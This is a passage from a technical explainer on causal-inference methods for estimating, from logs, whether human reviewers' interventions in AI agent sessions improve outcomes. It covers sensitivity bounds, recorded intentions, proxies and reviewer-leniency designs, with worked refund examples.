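Errors were also smaller for campaigns aimed at new customers than for those aimed at people who had probably dealt with the advertiser already. Gordon and colleagues suspect that targeting the latter group introduces more selection that the data can't explain. By analogy, an analyst might expect less confounding where company rules require reviewers to look at every refund above a fixed amount than where reviewers choose when to interrupt. But reviewers still decide what to do after looking, and the average error remained high even in the most favourable kinds of campaign.

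## Bounding the effect when the missing signal cannot be recovered

If nobody can find out which flagged steps came with a warning, no estimator will recover the true effect of +20 points from the shop's log. An analyst can still bound the effect by working out the lowest and highest values that fit the data. These bounds are widest when she assumes nothing about the signal, and they narrow if she assumes a limit on how strongly it influenced the reviewers.

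### Bounds that assume nothing about the signal

In the hidden-warning example, reviewers intervened at half of the flagged steps, and 58% of those sessions succeeded. The success rate from always intervening also depends on how often sessions in the other half would have succeeded with an intervention, which nobody observed but which must lie between 0 and 100%. Always intervening therefore succeeds in at least 0.5 × 58 + 0.5 × 0 = 29% of sessions and at most 0.5 × 58 + 0.5 × 100 = 79%. By the same reasoning, never intervening succeeds in between 34% and 84%. The effect of intervening therefore lies between 29 − 84 = −55 and 79 − 34 = +45 percentage points.

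Charles Manski published bounds of this kind in 1990. With a yes/no outcome and one decision per session, they cut the range of possible effects from 200 percentage points to 100, whatever the data. That range always includes zero, so the bounds alone can't show whether interventions help. Namkoong and colleagues consider them too conservative for deciding which of two actions is better.

The bounds can be more useful for comparing current practice with never intervening, because only the success rate of never intervening is unknown. Current practice succeeds in 63% of sessions, and never intervening would succeed in 34% to 84%, so the gain from review lies between −21 and +29 points. The width of this range, 50 points, equals the share of sessions with an intervention. If reviewers intervened in 4% of sessions, the range would be 4 points wide, which may be narrow enough to act on. In long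 sessions, the range can be wide even if interventions are rare at each step. If reviewers intervene at 5% of steps, independently each time, 92% of 50-step sessions contain at least one intervention, and the range is 92 points wide.

### Limiting how far the signal moves reviewers

To get narrower bounds, the analyst has to assume something about the signal. The most common choice is the marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006. It works with odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Let e be the propensity, the chance of an intervention given the logged history, and let e(u) be the chance when the reviewer's signal, u, is also known. The model assumes that for every possible signal

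1/Λ ≤ [e(u) / (1 − e(u))] ÷ [e / (1 − e)] ≤ Λ.

The sensitivity parameter Λ (Lambda) is the largest factor by which the signal can multiply or divide the odds of intervention. At Λ = 1 the signal has no influence, and sequential ignorability holds. In the hidden-warning example, the log alone gives a 50% chance of intervention, so the odds are 1. A warning raises the chance to 80% (odds of 4) and its absence lowers the chance to 20% (odds of 1/4), so the true Λ is 4.

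For a yes/no outcome, the bounds follow from Bayes' rule. Let m be the success rate in the sessions where reviewers intervened, and q the unknown success rate if they had intervened in the other sessions. The derivation assumes that sequential ignorability would hold given both the log and the missing signal.

1. By Bayes' rule, q / m equals the odds against intervention among sessions that would succeed with one, divided by the odds against intervention among all sessions.
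2. The sessions that would succeed with an intervention are a mixture of sessions with different signals. The chance of intervention among them is an average of the values e(u), so the ratio in step 1 can't leave the range from 1/Λ to Λ. Hence m/Λ ≤ q ≤ Λm.
3. The same argument applies to the sessions that would fail with an intervention, so (1 − m)/Λ ≤ 1 − q ≤ Λ(1 − m).
4. Both conditions must hold, which gives

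max[m/Λ, 1 − Λ(1 − m)] ≤ q ≤ min[Λm, 1 − (1 − m)/Λ].

Step 3, the limit on failures, is easy to forget, but the upper bound is much looser without it. With Λ = 4 and m = 58%, step 2 alone would allow q to be as high as 232%. Step 3 lowers the maximum to 1 − 0.42/4 = 89.5%.

| Policy | Success where reviewers followed it | Possible success elsewhere | Policy value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always intervene | 58% | 14.5% to 89.5% | 36.25% to 73.75% |
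| Never intervene | 68% | 17% to 92% | 42.5% to 80% |

The effect therefore lies between 36.25 − 80 = −44 points and 73.75 − 42.5 = +31 points.

These bounds are sharp, meaning that no narrower ones are valid without further assumptions. For example, the hidden signal in a different shop might be a hint that misleads reviewers. At the half of steps with the hint, they intervene 80% of the time, and the success rate is 72.5% with an intervention and 100% without. At the other half, they intervene 20% of the time, and the success rate is 0% with an intervention and 60% without. Interventions lower success by 44 points on average, yet the log again shows 58% success with an intervention (0.8 × 72.5) and 68% without (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 60). We therefore cannot use the log to distinguish this shop from the one where interventions add 20 points.

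| Λ | Chance of intervention, depending on the signal | Possible effect, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | −10 |
| 1.31 | 43% to 57% | −20 to 0 |
| 2 | 33% to 67% | −33 to +17 |
| 2.2 | 31% to 69% | −35 to +20 |
| 4 | 20% to 80% | −44 to +31 |
| No limit | 0% to 100% | −55 to +45 |

The standard estimate of −10 keeps its sign only while Λ is below 1.31. A signal that raises a reviewer's chance of intervening from 50% to 57% would make the sign uncertain. A phone call from the warehouse very likely has more influence than that, so an analyst who reports 1.31 next to the estimate gives the shop a good reason not to cut its review budget.

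The bounds first include the true effect of +20 at Λ = 2.2, although the true Λ is 4. The bounds at any Λ allow for the signal that would bias the estimate most, given that much influence on reviewers. A warning in this example predicts the outcome only moderately well, so it biases the estimate less than the bounds at Λ = 4 allow.

Larger effects can take much more confounding to explain away. Suppose another company's reviewers also intervene at half of the flagged steps, but 95% of the sessions where they intervene succeed, compared with 40% of the others. The estimated effect is +55 points, and the lower bound stays above zero until Λ reaches 12. To explain the whole difference, a hidden signal would have to move reviewers between an 8% and a 92% chance of intervening, and also predict outcomes in the way that most inflates the estimate.

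Better prediction of outcomes narrows the bounds too, even if it removes no confounding. If 50% of sessions with an intervention succeed and Λ = 2, then q lies between 25% and 75%. Suppose the log contains a feature, unrelated to the reviewers' decisions, that splits the sessions into equal groups with success rates of 10% and 90%. The bounds on q are then 5% to 20% in one group and 80% to 95% in the other. Averaging them gives overall bounds of 42.5% to 57.5%, a range of 15 points instead of 50.

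Software can already compute such bounds from a finite log when there is a single decision. In *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025) derive sharp, closed-form bounds on a policy's value and a statistically efficient estimator. Their method allows more than two options per decision, so it could treat blocking, editing and taking over as separate choices.

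### Rosenbaum's Gamma

Many papers use an older parameter, the statistician Paul Rosenbaum's Γ (Gamma). It limits the ratio of the odds of intervention under any two values of the signal. Λ instead compares the odds under one value of the signal with the odds given the log alone. In the hidden-warning example, the odds are 4 with a warning and 1/4 without, so Γ is 4 ÷ (1/4) = 16.

The odds given the log alone always lie between the lowest and highest odds that the signal produces, so Λ ≤ Γ ≤ Λ². Bruns-Smith (2022), in *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain*, notes that the pairwise parameter Γ grows roughly like the square of Λ.

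Bruns-Smith writes Γ for the quantity defined here as Λ, as do Hess and colleagues, so an analyst who reads that a finding "holds up to Γ = 4" needs to check the definition. If Γ instead compares the odds at two values of the signal, and those values change the odds by the same factor in opposite directions, the finding holds only up to Λ = 2.

### How a weak signal biases long sessions

A weak unlogged signal can bias the estimate only to a limited degree when each session has one decision, but over many steps it can make the estimate almost completely wrong. Namkoong and colleagues show this with an example in which interventions have no effect.

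In the agent version of this example, half of all tasks succeed and half fail, whatever reviewers do. Reviewers can weakly predict which tasks will succeed, and they intervene at 59% of the steps in those tasks and 41% of the steps in the others. The odds of intervention are √2 and 1/√2, so Γ = 2. The log contains only the decisions and outcomes.

At each step, reviewers are √2 times as likely to intervene in a task that will succeed as in one that will fail (59% against 41%). Interventions at all ten steps are therefore (√2)¹⁰ = 2⁵ = 32 times as likely in a task that will succeed, so 32 out of 33 sessions with ten interventions succeed (97%). Among sessions without any intervention, 1 in 33 succeeds. The standard estimators treat these rates as the values of always intervening and never intervening.

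| Steps per session | Apparent success, always intervening | Apparent success, never intervening | True success of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 41% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 33% | 50% |
| 4 | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| 10 | 97% | 3% | 50% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 50% |

At ten steps, interventions appear to add 94 points, although they add nothing. If reviewers instead intervened slightly more often in tasks that were going to fail, the two columns would swap and interventions would appear to subtract 94 points. A log of ten million sessions would show the same error, so small samples are not the cause, even though only about 25 out of 10,000 sessions have an intervention at every step.

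The bias grows with each decision because reviewers keep acting on the same signal. Each decision is a little more evidence of that signal, so selecting sessions with ten identical decisions selects strongly for it, even though it barely affects any single decision. Agent sessions fit this pattern when one person supervises the whole session and acts on a hunch about how it will end.

### One confounded step

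Namkoong and colleagues conclude that logs can almost never settle the question if a hidden signal may affect every decision. They therefore bound the effect in a less pessimistic case, where the signal affects the decision at one known step and all other decisions depend only on the logged history and chance. The signal may still influence the session's outcome in any way.

A naive bound divides the weight of every good outcome by Γ and multiplies the weight of every bad one by Γ. This is valid but very loose. Suppose that 90% of sessions succeed after an intervention at the confounded step, that reviewers intervene in half of all sessions, and that Γ = 2. With success scored as 1 and failure as 0, the naive lower bound for always intervening is 45%. The bound is this low because it halves the weight of the successes, and doubling the weight of the failures doesn't make up the difference,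 so the reweighted sessions no longer add up to 100%.

The tighter bound of Namkoong and colleagues requires that they do. If reviewers had intervened in the sessions they left alone, the odds of success there could then be at most Γ times lower than in the sessions where they did intervene. With Γ = 2, odds of 9 to 1 (90%) could fall to 4.5 to 1 (82%). The half of sessions that had an intervention keeps its 90% success rate, so the lower bound across all sessions is 86%. For more complicated outcomes, an analyst can compute the bound with a regression that gives sessions ending worse than predicted Γ times the weight of those ending better. The other steps use ordinary propensity weights.

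The researchers tested the method on simulated patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They compared a policy that gives antibiotics at once with one that initially withholds them. The policies are otherwise identical, and giving antibiotics at once is better in the simulation. Undocumented illnesses influenced the simulated doctors' first decision (Γ = 5), while later decisions, in a sequence of up to five steps, depended only on recorded measurements.

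The researchers measured how much confounding this finding could withstand by raising Γ until the bounds for the two policies met. That value, which they call the design sensitivity, was 5.6 for their method and 1.75 for the naive bound. Only their method's tighter bounds could support the correct conclusion while allowing for as much confounding as the data contained.

A second simulation, of speech therapy for children with autism, shows how the bounds can prevent a mistake. Therapists chose at week 12 which children would get a speech device, using a hidden variable (Γ = 2) that indicated who would benefit. In one version, the worse of two treatment plans looked better under the standard estimate. The lower bound for that plan was low enough that confounding alone could explain its apparent advantage.

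One-step confounding is most plausible for agents when only one decision per session involves human discretion. For example, a person might approve the final payment after software has reviewed every earlier step from the logged text. It is also plausible when a senior reviewer picks the agent's cases and clerks then follow a checklist.

The assumption that unlogged information affects only the first decision isn't plausible for the refund session that began with a call from the warehouse. If the agent proposes a partial refund after the first rejection, the reviewer will probably reject that too, because she still knows the box was empty. Handing the case to a colleague after the first decision would make the assumption more plausible, provided the colleague sees only the log.

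Namkoong and colleagues found that beyond about ten steps, too few sessions matched the policies under study, the positivity problem that affects all weighting methods. Their approach also can't solve the optimisation problem that two to five confounded steps would create.

### Bounds for signals at every step

When a signal may affect every decision, the width of the bounds depends heavily on how long the signal lasts. For example, a brief outage that the reviewer notices but that isn't logged influences one decision and what happens next, while her memory of a customer's earlier returns influences the whole session.

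Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, allow the missing signal to be fixed from the start, to take a new, unrelated value at each step, or to combine the two. They exclude signals that respond to earlier interventions, and warn that allowing arbitrary signals of that kind may require "exponentially conservative" bounds. Their bounds are sharp, but computing them is a hard optimisation problem, which they can solve only approximately beyond small cases. The bounds also apply to the long-run average of a process that never ends, so they might suit an agent that monitors servers all year but are a poor fit for a refund case that closes after six steps.

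Bruns-Smith deals with processes of limited length. He assumes that the signal takes a new, unrelated value at every step, so that it affects the future only through what the log records next. The analyst can then work backwards from the last step, as in the g-formula, taking the worst case at each step. Because Λ by itself allows for the most damaging signal, Bruns-Smith adds a second parameter, Δ (Delta), to limit how strongly the signal affects what happens next. In one of his four test problems, a small grid that an agent has to cross, the bounds with Δ = 2 showed that the new policy was better than the old one at every Λ he tried, up to 10, while the bounds without Δ showed this only for Λ below 3.

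To measure how much it matters to assume that the missing signal does not carry over between steps, Bruns-Smith compared his bounds with those of Namkoong and colleagues when only the first step was confounded. In a version of Mountain Car, the estimate that ignored confounding was −15.7. His lower bound was −16.0 and theirs was −64.5. The two methods define their parameters differently, so he repeated the comparison with the parameters set to equal values. The bounds of Namkoong and colleagues improved in two of the four test problems but remained unusable in the other two, including Mountain Car. Bruns-Smith's narrower bounds are wrong if reviewers remember what they learned at an earlier step. He considers the assumption unreasonable for most medical data, where hidden conditions persist from one visit to the next.

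*Sensitivity models and bounds under sequential unmeasured confounding in longitudinal studies* (Tan, 2023) gives each step its own Λ and allows signals to last for any number of steps, change or respond to earlier interventions. The bounds are sharp, and an analyst who knew the exact probabilities behind the log could calculate them by convex optimisation, a type of problem that computers solve reliably. However, Tan covers only fixed sequences such as "always intervene" or "never intervene", and leaves estimation from a finite log to later work.

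Tan's bounds widen as sessions get longer. Suppose that reviewers intervene at 5% of steps, whatever the history, and that 2% of sessions would fail if they never intervened, as estimated from the log. Without the intervention, the sessions that got one at a given step could have failed at up to Λ times the rate of the others, so each step can multiply the overall failure rate by as much as 0.95 + 0.05Λ. With Λ = 2, that factor is 1.05, and the true failure rate could be as high as 3.3% for ten steps and 23% for 50.

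The failure rate can grow much faster for policies that reviewers seldom follow. If reviewers make the same decision as the policy only half the time, each step can multiply the failure rate by 1.5, and 2% becomes 34% after seven steps. Asking about fewer steps again tightens the bound. If the analyst asks only what would happen without interventions at three payment steps, where reviewers intervene 5% of the time, the failure rate can rise to at most 2.3%.

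*Sensitivity analysis for incremental effects*, a 2026 paper on victimisation and offending, extends these results by applying the marginal sensitivity model to policies that shift the chance of treatment at each step instead of fixing every decision. This approach would suit a company that wants to know what happens if its reviewers intervene somewhat less often. The paper characterises the sharp bounds but reports technical obstacles to building practical estimators, and it does not yet provide a tool for ordinary agent logs.

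Alvarez and Ferrando (2026), in *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, bound the effect without Λ. Like Bruns-Smith, they assume that each hidden signal lasts for one step, but they don't limit its strength. At each step, sessions in which reviewers departed from the policy could, under the policy, have moved to any state the analyst considers possible. Taking the worst case at each step, working backwards from the last, gives sharp bounds, even when the policy depends on the history. The bounds tend to be wide where reviewers often departed from the policy. Alvarez and Ferrando also treat the probabilities behind the log as known, so an analyst with a few thousand sessions would need a further method to account for sampling error.

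| Bounds | Signals that last one step | Signals the reviewer remembers | Method for a finite log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kallus and Zhou | Yes | Only if fixed from the start | Yes, approximate |
| Bruns-Smith | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tan | Yes | Yes | Not yet |
| Alvarez and Ferrando | Yes, of any strength | No | Not yet |

Reviewers usually remember what they have heard, so Tan's assumptions are the most realistic for agent sessions. Until somebody develops an estimator for those assumptions, the practical options are to limit the question to one decision or to assume that reviewers forget.

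### Choosing a value for Λ

The analyst can't estimate Λ from the log, because the shop with the warnings and the shop with the coin have identical logs but Λ values of 4 and 1. Namkoong and colleagues recommend asking experts, such as the doctors who made the decisions. Reviewers are unlikely to have an opinion about odds ratios, but they can answer a question like "Of ten refunds that look like this one on your screen, how many would you reject? How many if the warehouse had phoned?" Answers of five and eight imply an odds ratio of 4. The analyst should ask about several kinds of signal, since the strongest one determines Λ.

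A second approach is to drop a logged variable and measure how much it influenced reviewers' decisions. In the coding-agent example, reviewers correct 80% of flagged code and 20% of unflagged code. If the analyst drops the error flag, reviewers appear to correct half of all code in sessions with an unedited plan, which is odds of 1. Including the flag changes these odds to 4 for flagged code and 1/4 for unflagged code, so the dropped flag acts like a hidden signal with Λ = 4. The analyst can then report how wide the bounds would be if the hidden signal were as influential as the error flag.

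In sessions with an edited plan, flags are rarer, so reviewers correct only 32% of the code, which is odds of 0.47. A flag raises the odds to 4, a factor of 8.5. Since Λ must cover every history, the benchmark for the flag is the larger ratio, 8.5. In a real log with thousands of histories, the largest ratio will often come from model error or from a history that occurred only a few times. A high percentile of the ratios is more stable, but the resulting bounds no longer cover every case the model allows.

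The benchmark also depends on which other variables remain. If the log holds both an error flag and the error message, dropping the flag alone changes almost nothing because the message contains the same information, so a strong signal would look weak. It is safer to drop related variables together, such as everything the reviewer could learn from the automated check.

A more basic weakness is that a missing signal can be much stronger than the recorded ones. Companies log what their software can capture, while reviewers may rely most on what it can't. After a call about an empty box, a reviewer could reject 99% of such refunds. If she would otherwise reject half, the factor is 99, far above any benchmark from the coding log. The method can't be used in the hidden-warning example, because all the flagged steps look the same and there is no variable to drop.

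Benchmarks for Λ also ignore the outcome, so a harmless signal, such as the length of a reviewer's queue, can produce a large benchmark. *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML* (2025), a case study at the travel company Booking.com, describes methods with separate parameters for the signal's link to the treatment and its link to the outcome. An analyst can benchmark both parameters by dropping a variable and recording how much this worsens her predictions of the decision and of success.

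If the analyst has some outside information about the signal, she can replace the worst case with a range of plausible cases. Rose and colleagues assign probability distributions to the signal's links with the decision and the outcome, draw values from them many times, and correct the estimate for each draw. They advise basing the distributions on another dataset that contains the missing variable, and making them wider if no such dataset exists. A shop could use records from a month in which staff wrote down every call from the warehouse. The resulting interval is usually easier to act on than worst-case bounds, but it relies on more assumptions. Rose and colleagues' version assumes that the signal stays fixed throughout the session and adds the same amount to the outcome whatever the reviewers do.

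Bounds from a different source can also help calibrate Λ. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) does this with a job training study in which eligibility was random. The random eligibility gives bounds on the effect of training without assuming any limit on the hidden signal. The paper then examines how far Λ can rise before its own bounds become more conservative than those. A company could make the same comparison if some of its interventions had been assigned at random.

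*Sharp Instrumental Variable Bounds under The Marginal Sensitivity Model* (Olivas-Martinez and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2026) combines a limit on the hidden signal with an instrument, a variable that affects the treatment but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. Together, these assumptions imply patterns that the data must show. If a log lacks those patterns, either the instrument is invalid or the chosen Λ is too small.

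## Recorded intentions, proxies and reviewer assignment as substitutes for the missing signal

The bounds in the hidden-warning example are wide because the logs don't show which flagged steps came with a warning. A shop can't add this to old logs, but it can record more from now on. It may also already have data related to the warnings, such as the phone system's call records, or a separate record of who reviewed each refund. With any of these, an analyst who accepts some new assumptions can get a single estimate instead of a range of possible effects.

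### What to record when the reviewer decides

| Record at every flagged step | Use in the analysis |
|---|---|
| A snapshot of the reviewer's screen | Narrows down which parts of the history could have influenced her |
| Whether she used outside information, and what kind | Turns the missing signal into a logged variable |
| Whether she looked, even if she did nothing | Separates a considered approval from a step nobody saw |
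| Who she is, and how she came to get the session | Allows comparisons between strict and lenient reviewers |
| What she means to do, before it takes effect | Splits sessions by what only she knows |

Recording outside information is the most direct remedy. If reviewers in the hidden-warning example ticked a box whenever they had a warning, the analyst could adjust for it and get the true average effect of +20 points. Careless recording removes only part of the bias. If reviewers forget to tick the box for one warning in five, regardless of what they then decide, the adjusted estimate is +9 points, which is much better than the raw −10 but less than half the true effect.

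The software has to ask for a reason at every flagged step, even when the reviewer does nothing. Many review tools ask only when somebody rejects an action, and adjusting for text that exists only after an intervention creates a new bias. A reviewer who has already acted may also give the reason that is easiest to defend, so a mandatory form will probably collect many entries like "against policy". If she writes after the session has ended, knowing the result can also affect her memory. If she remembers her hunches mainly when the agent went on to fail, hunches will predict failure in the records even if they didn't at the time.

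The reviewer's identity is easy to log. Gao and Yin use it to set a separate limit, Λ, on how far private information may shift each reviewer's decisions. A shop might allow a large Λ for the reviewer who sits next to the warehouse and a small one for a colleague in another city, which would narrow the bounds for the colleague's sessions.

### What a recorded intention adds

Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet (2024), in *Optimal regimes for algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, propose asking people what they intend to do just before an intervention sets the decision for them. In their example, somebody asks a doctor whether she would transfer a patient to intensive care if the choice were hers, and records the answer. An agent's review screen could record a reviewer's intention with one click, by storing "reject" before acting on it.

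In the hidden-warning example, reviewers mostly intend to intervene when they have a warning, so their answer about whether they intend to intervene gives information about the warning even if nobody records it.

| Reviewer's intention | Success with intervention | Success without | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervene | 58% | 32% | +26 points |
| Leave alone | 82% | 68% | +14 points |

An ordinary log contains only the 58% and the 68%, because reviewers always do what they intend. If the software carries out every intention, recording intentions duplicates the decision column. To learn the 32%, the analyst needs steps where the reviewer meant to intervene but the intervention did not happen. Whether the intention takes effect must also be independent of the potential outcomes, given the log and the intention.

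Deliberate random overrides meet this condition by design. If a company overrode one in ten of its reviewers' intentions, 1,000 flagged steps would include 50 where the reviewer wanted to intervene and couldn't, and about 16 of those 50 sessions would succeed.

Accidents can also supply such steps. For example, a rejection may arrive after a timeout, when the agent has already sent the payment. But reviewers probably take longest over the hardest cases, so timeouts may be more common in sessions that were going to fail. A timeout can also cancel an intended correction but can hardly produce an unintended one. At best, then, accidents can be used to estimate the 26-point effect but not the 14-point effect, which a company needs if it is considering more interventions.

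Stensrud and colleagues give another method that needs no overridden intentions. It combines an ordinary log, in which the decision is the intention, with the average success rate of always intervening from some other source, such as an experiment on similar sessions. That average is a mixture of the steps where reviewers chose to intervene and the steps where they didn't, so the analyst can solve for the unknown part:

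E[Y(1) | A = 0] = (E[Y(1)] − P(A = 1) × E[Y | A = 1]) / P(A = 0).

In the example this is (70 − 0.5 × 58) / 0.5 = 82%. The same calculation for never intervening gives (50 − 0.5 × 68) / 0.5 = 32%. A company could therefore learn both effects from an experiment that ignores intentions, provided the experiment and the log cover the same kind of sessions.

### Rules that use the reviewer's choice

Once both effects are known, software can take the reviewer's intended choice as an input. Stensrud and colleagues prove that the best rule of this kind does at least as well as both the best rule based on the log alone and the reviewers' own decisions. Under such a rule, the reviewer follows the software's recommendation, does what she intended or does the opposite, depending on the history.

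Stensrud and colleagues give a historical case in which doing the opposite would have been better. In the 19th century, Ignaz Semmelweis noticed that women sent to prestigious hospital wards because doctors expected complications died more often of fever. These women often needed surgery, and their doctors came to them from autopsies without washing their hands. Until this practice changed, the women doctors chose for those wards would have been safer elsewhere.

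Wang, Shi and Qi call this approach super policy learning in *Blessing from Human-AI Interaction* (2022; published in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* in 2025), and extend it to more than two options and to sequences of decisions. In their simplest example, the best rule based on recorded data alone has an average reward of 0.4. A person who acts on a hidden feature and always reads it correctly averages 0.6. A rule that combines her choices with the recorded data averages 1.0. The combined rule also averages 1.0 with someone who always misreads the feature and would average −0.6 alone, because consistent mistakes are just as informative. If the person's choices are unrelated to the feature, the combined rule averages 0.4.

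The reviewer's choice improves on the best log-based rule only if, for some histories, intervening helps under one of her intentions and hurts under the other. In the hidden-warning example it helps under both, so the best rule is to intervene at every flagged step, whatever she intends. But if an intervention costs a fifth of what a success is worth, the net effects are +6 points where she means to intervene and −6 where she doesn't, so the best rule is to follow her intention.

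These guarantees assume that reviewers keep forming intentions as they did in the data. Stensrud and colleagues warn that people may change their answers once they know an algorithm uses them. The problem is worse over many steps, according to *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* (Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud, 2026). People have little reason to think about a choice that has no effect, so their answers may become less reliable if the software keeps overruling them. Some trials have recorded a preference before a single decision, but nobody has yet done this for a sequence of decisions.

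Laurendeau and colleagues therefore propose initiation regimes, in which a person makes the decisions at first and an algorithm takes over for good at a step that can differ between cases. A trial of blood-thinning drugs worked roughly like this. For 79% of the patients assigned to computer dosing, physicians chose the dose for the first three weeks, until the computer had enough history for them to trust it. Patients in the computer group stayed closer to the target for blood clotting than those whose physicians set the dose throughout. This arrangement might suit refund sessions where the reviewer's outside information matters most at the start and later tool calls add the same facts to the log.

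Learning the best time to switch takes more data than the one-step method does. Laurendeau and colleagues prove that when sessions have several steps, an ordinary log is not enough, even combined with a conventional trial that randomises every decision from the beginning. One design that works lets reviewers handle each session until a randomly chosen step, then randomises the remaining decisions. With five yes-or-no decisions and no other variables, that design has 63 arms, compared with 32 for the conventional trial.

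### Proxies for the warning

A company that has recorded neither warnings nor overridden intentions may still have two imperfect proxies for the warnings. Proximal causal inference combines them to remove the confounding. Wang and colleagues use this method to learn super policies from existing data.

A decision proxy, Z, is related to the hidden signal and may affect the reviewer's decision, but it has no other connection to the outcome. An outcome proxy, W, is related to the signal and perhaps to the outcome, but neither the reviewer's decision nor the decision proxy affects it. For patients who control their own brain stimulation according to how they feel, Wang and colleagues suggest medical history as a decision proxy and anxiety ratings from a questionnaire completed before treatment as an outcome proxy.

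For refunds, Z could be a phone record that the warehouse rang the reviewer shortly before her decision, without the content of the call. W could be what staff later find in the returned box. Suppose the warehouse rang before 80% of the steps with a warning and 20% of the steps without one, since some warnings come by chat and some calls are about other things. As in the negative-control example, 60% of boxes are empty where there was a warning and 10% where there was none. The warning itself is still missing from the data, and 1,000 flagged steps look like this:

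| Decision | Call on record | Steps | Empty boxes | Full boxes | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Yes | 340 | 194 | 146 | 178 |
| Intervention | No | 160 | 56 | 104 | 112 |
| No intervention | Yes | 160 | 56 | 104 | 80 |
| No intervention | No | 340 | 44 | 296 | 260 |

The analyst looks for a bridge function, q. It assigns a score to each combination of outcome proxy, decision and history, such that the average score equals the success rate at every value of the hidden signal U:

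E[q(W, a, H) | U, H, A = a] = E[Y | U, H, A = a].

Nobody can solve this directly, because U is missing. Under the proxy assumptions, the analyst can put the phone record in its place. For interventions, let x be the score of an empty box and y the score of a full one. The first two rows of the table give

194x + 146y = 178,
56x + 104y = 112,

so x = 0.18 and y = 0.98. The other two rows give scores of −0.28 and 0.92 for no intervention. As with doubly robust scores, only the averages matter. Overall, 35% of boxes are empty, so always intervening has a value of 0.35 × 0.18 + 0.65 × 0.98 = 70%. Never intervening has a value of 0.35 × (−0.28) + 0.65 × 0.92 = 50%. The difference is the true effect of +20 points.

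The same scores also give the effects by intention. Half the boxes are empty in the sessions where reviewers intervened, so without intervention those sessions would have succeeded 0.5 × (−0.28) + 0.5 × 0.92 = 32% of the time. The effect is again +26 points.

The method also requires completeness, meaning that the proxies vary enough with the signal. If the warehouse rang equally often with and without a warning, the two equations for interventions would be multiples of each other and have no single solution. If calls were only slightly more common with a warning, small random errors in the counts could change the estimate greatly. The proxies also need enough values. Two kinds of phone record and two kinds of box can be enough for a yes-or-no warning, but generally not for a signal with three values, such as a warning, a reassurance and silence. The analyst can check in the data that Z and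 W are related, but she can't confirm that they capture everything the reviewers knew.

| Possible proxy | Role | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Record of a call from the warehouse | Decision | The call also prompts staff to recheck the box |
| Contents of the returned box | Outcome | Staff inspect more closely after a rejection |
| Time the reviewer spent on the screen | Decision | The delay makes the customer give up |
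| A survey the customer completed before the decision | Outcome | The reviewer reads the answers and acts on them |

Features computed from the logged history can't serve as either proxy, because the analyst already adjusts for that history. Small failures of the proxy assumptions can also shift the estimate. If staff inspect more closely after an intervention and record 70% and 20% of those boxes as empty, instead of 60% and 10%, the estimate rises from +20 to +30 points.

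When a session has several decisions, the main method of Wang and colleagues requires an outcome proxy at every step and uses an observation from before the session as the decision proxy. A customer's earlier returns would be a doubtful decision proxy, since dishonest customers may cause losses regardless of what any reviewer has heard. The efficient version of the algorithm also assumes that the hidden signal does not carry over from one step to the next, which is rarely true when one reviewer handles the whole session.

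### Reviewer assignment as an instrument

Some reviewers intervene more readily than others. If sessions are assigned to reviewers at random, the analyst can compare sessions handled by strict and lenient reviewers without knowing anything about the warnings. Economists call this a leniency design and have used it with bail judges, doctors and patent examiners. *Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2025) is a practical guide to the method.

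Suppose half the reviewers in the hidden-warning example are strict and half are lenient.

| | Strict reviewers | Lenient reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Intervene at steps with a warning | 95% | 65% |
| Intervene at steps without one | 35% | 5% |
| Intervene at all flagged steps | 65% | 35% |
| Success rate | 66% | 60% |

The log contains only the last two rows, but they are enough. Both groups receive the same mix of warned and unwarned steps, so the six extra successes per hundred must come from the 30 extra interventions. The effect is

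(66 − 60) / (65 − 35) = 6 / 30 = +20 points.

The estimate is much less precise than the raw comparison. Its 95% interval is about 13 to 27 points with 10,000 sessions and about −1 to 41 points with 1,000.

This is the average effect at steps where a strict reviewer would intervene and a lenient one would not. It equals the average over all flagged steps only because strictness adds the same 30 points to the intervention rate with and without a warning. Xia, Zhan and Zhang (2022), in *Estimating optimal treatment regimes in survival contexts using an instrumental variable*, make a similar assumption, called independent adherence type, to extend the narrower effect to everybody. If strictness instead added 30 points at warned steps and 10 at unwarned ones, the ratio would be +25. That would be the correct average effect of the extra interventions, but it would overstate the effect of always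 intervening.

An analyst who accepts Xia and colleagues' assumption can also recover the success rates of always intervening and never intervening. Steps with both an intervention and a success make up 39.5% of the strict reviewers' steps and 18.5% of the lenient reviewers'. Dividing this 21-point difference by the 30-point difference in intervention rates gives a 70% success rate for always intervening. The corresponding calculation for steps without an intervention gives 50% for never intervening. With these two rates, the formula from Stensrud and colleagues gives effects of +26 and +14 points by intention, without anyone overriding a reviewer.

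### Testing the three conditions

Reviewers must be assigned to sessions at random, or at least at random within known groups. At the US patent office, applications first go to a group of specialists, and many groups then use the last digit of the serial number to choose an examiner. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues therefore compare examiners only within the same group and year. Similarly, a shop might compare reviewers only within the same shift and type of refund.

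The analyst can test this condition with facts that were fixed before cases were assigned. In a sample of 32,514 patent applications, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues ran eight such checks, including one on the applicants' earlier venture funding, and found no significant difference at the 5% level in seven of them. In the refund example, if 35% of the boxes are empty for both strict and lenient reviewers, their cases are less likely to differ in some hidden way.

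Random assignment is usually the easiest condition to defend. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (2024) describes it as typically satisfied in studies of judges, but says the other two can be questionable.

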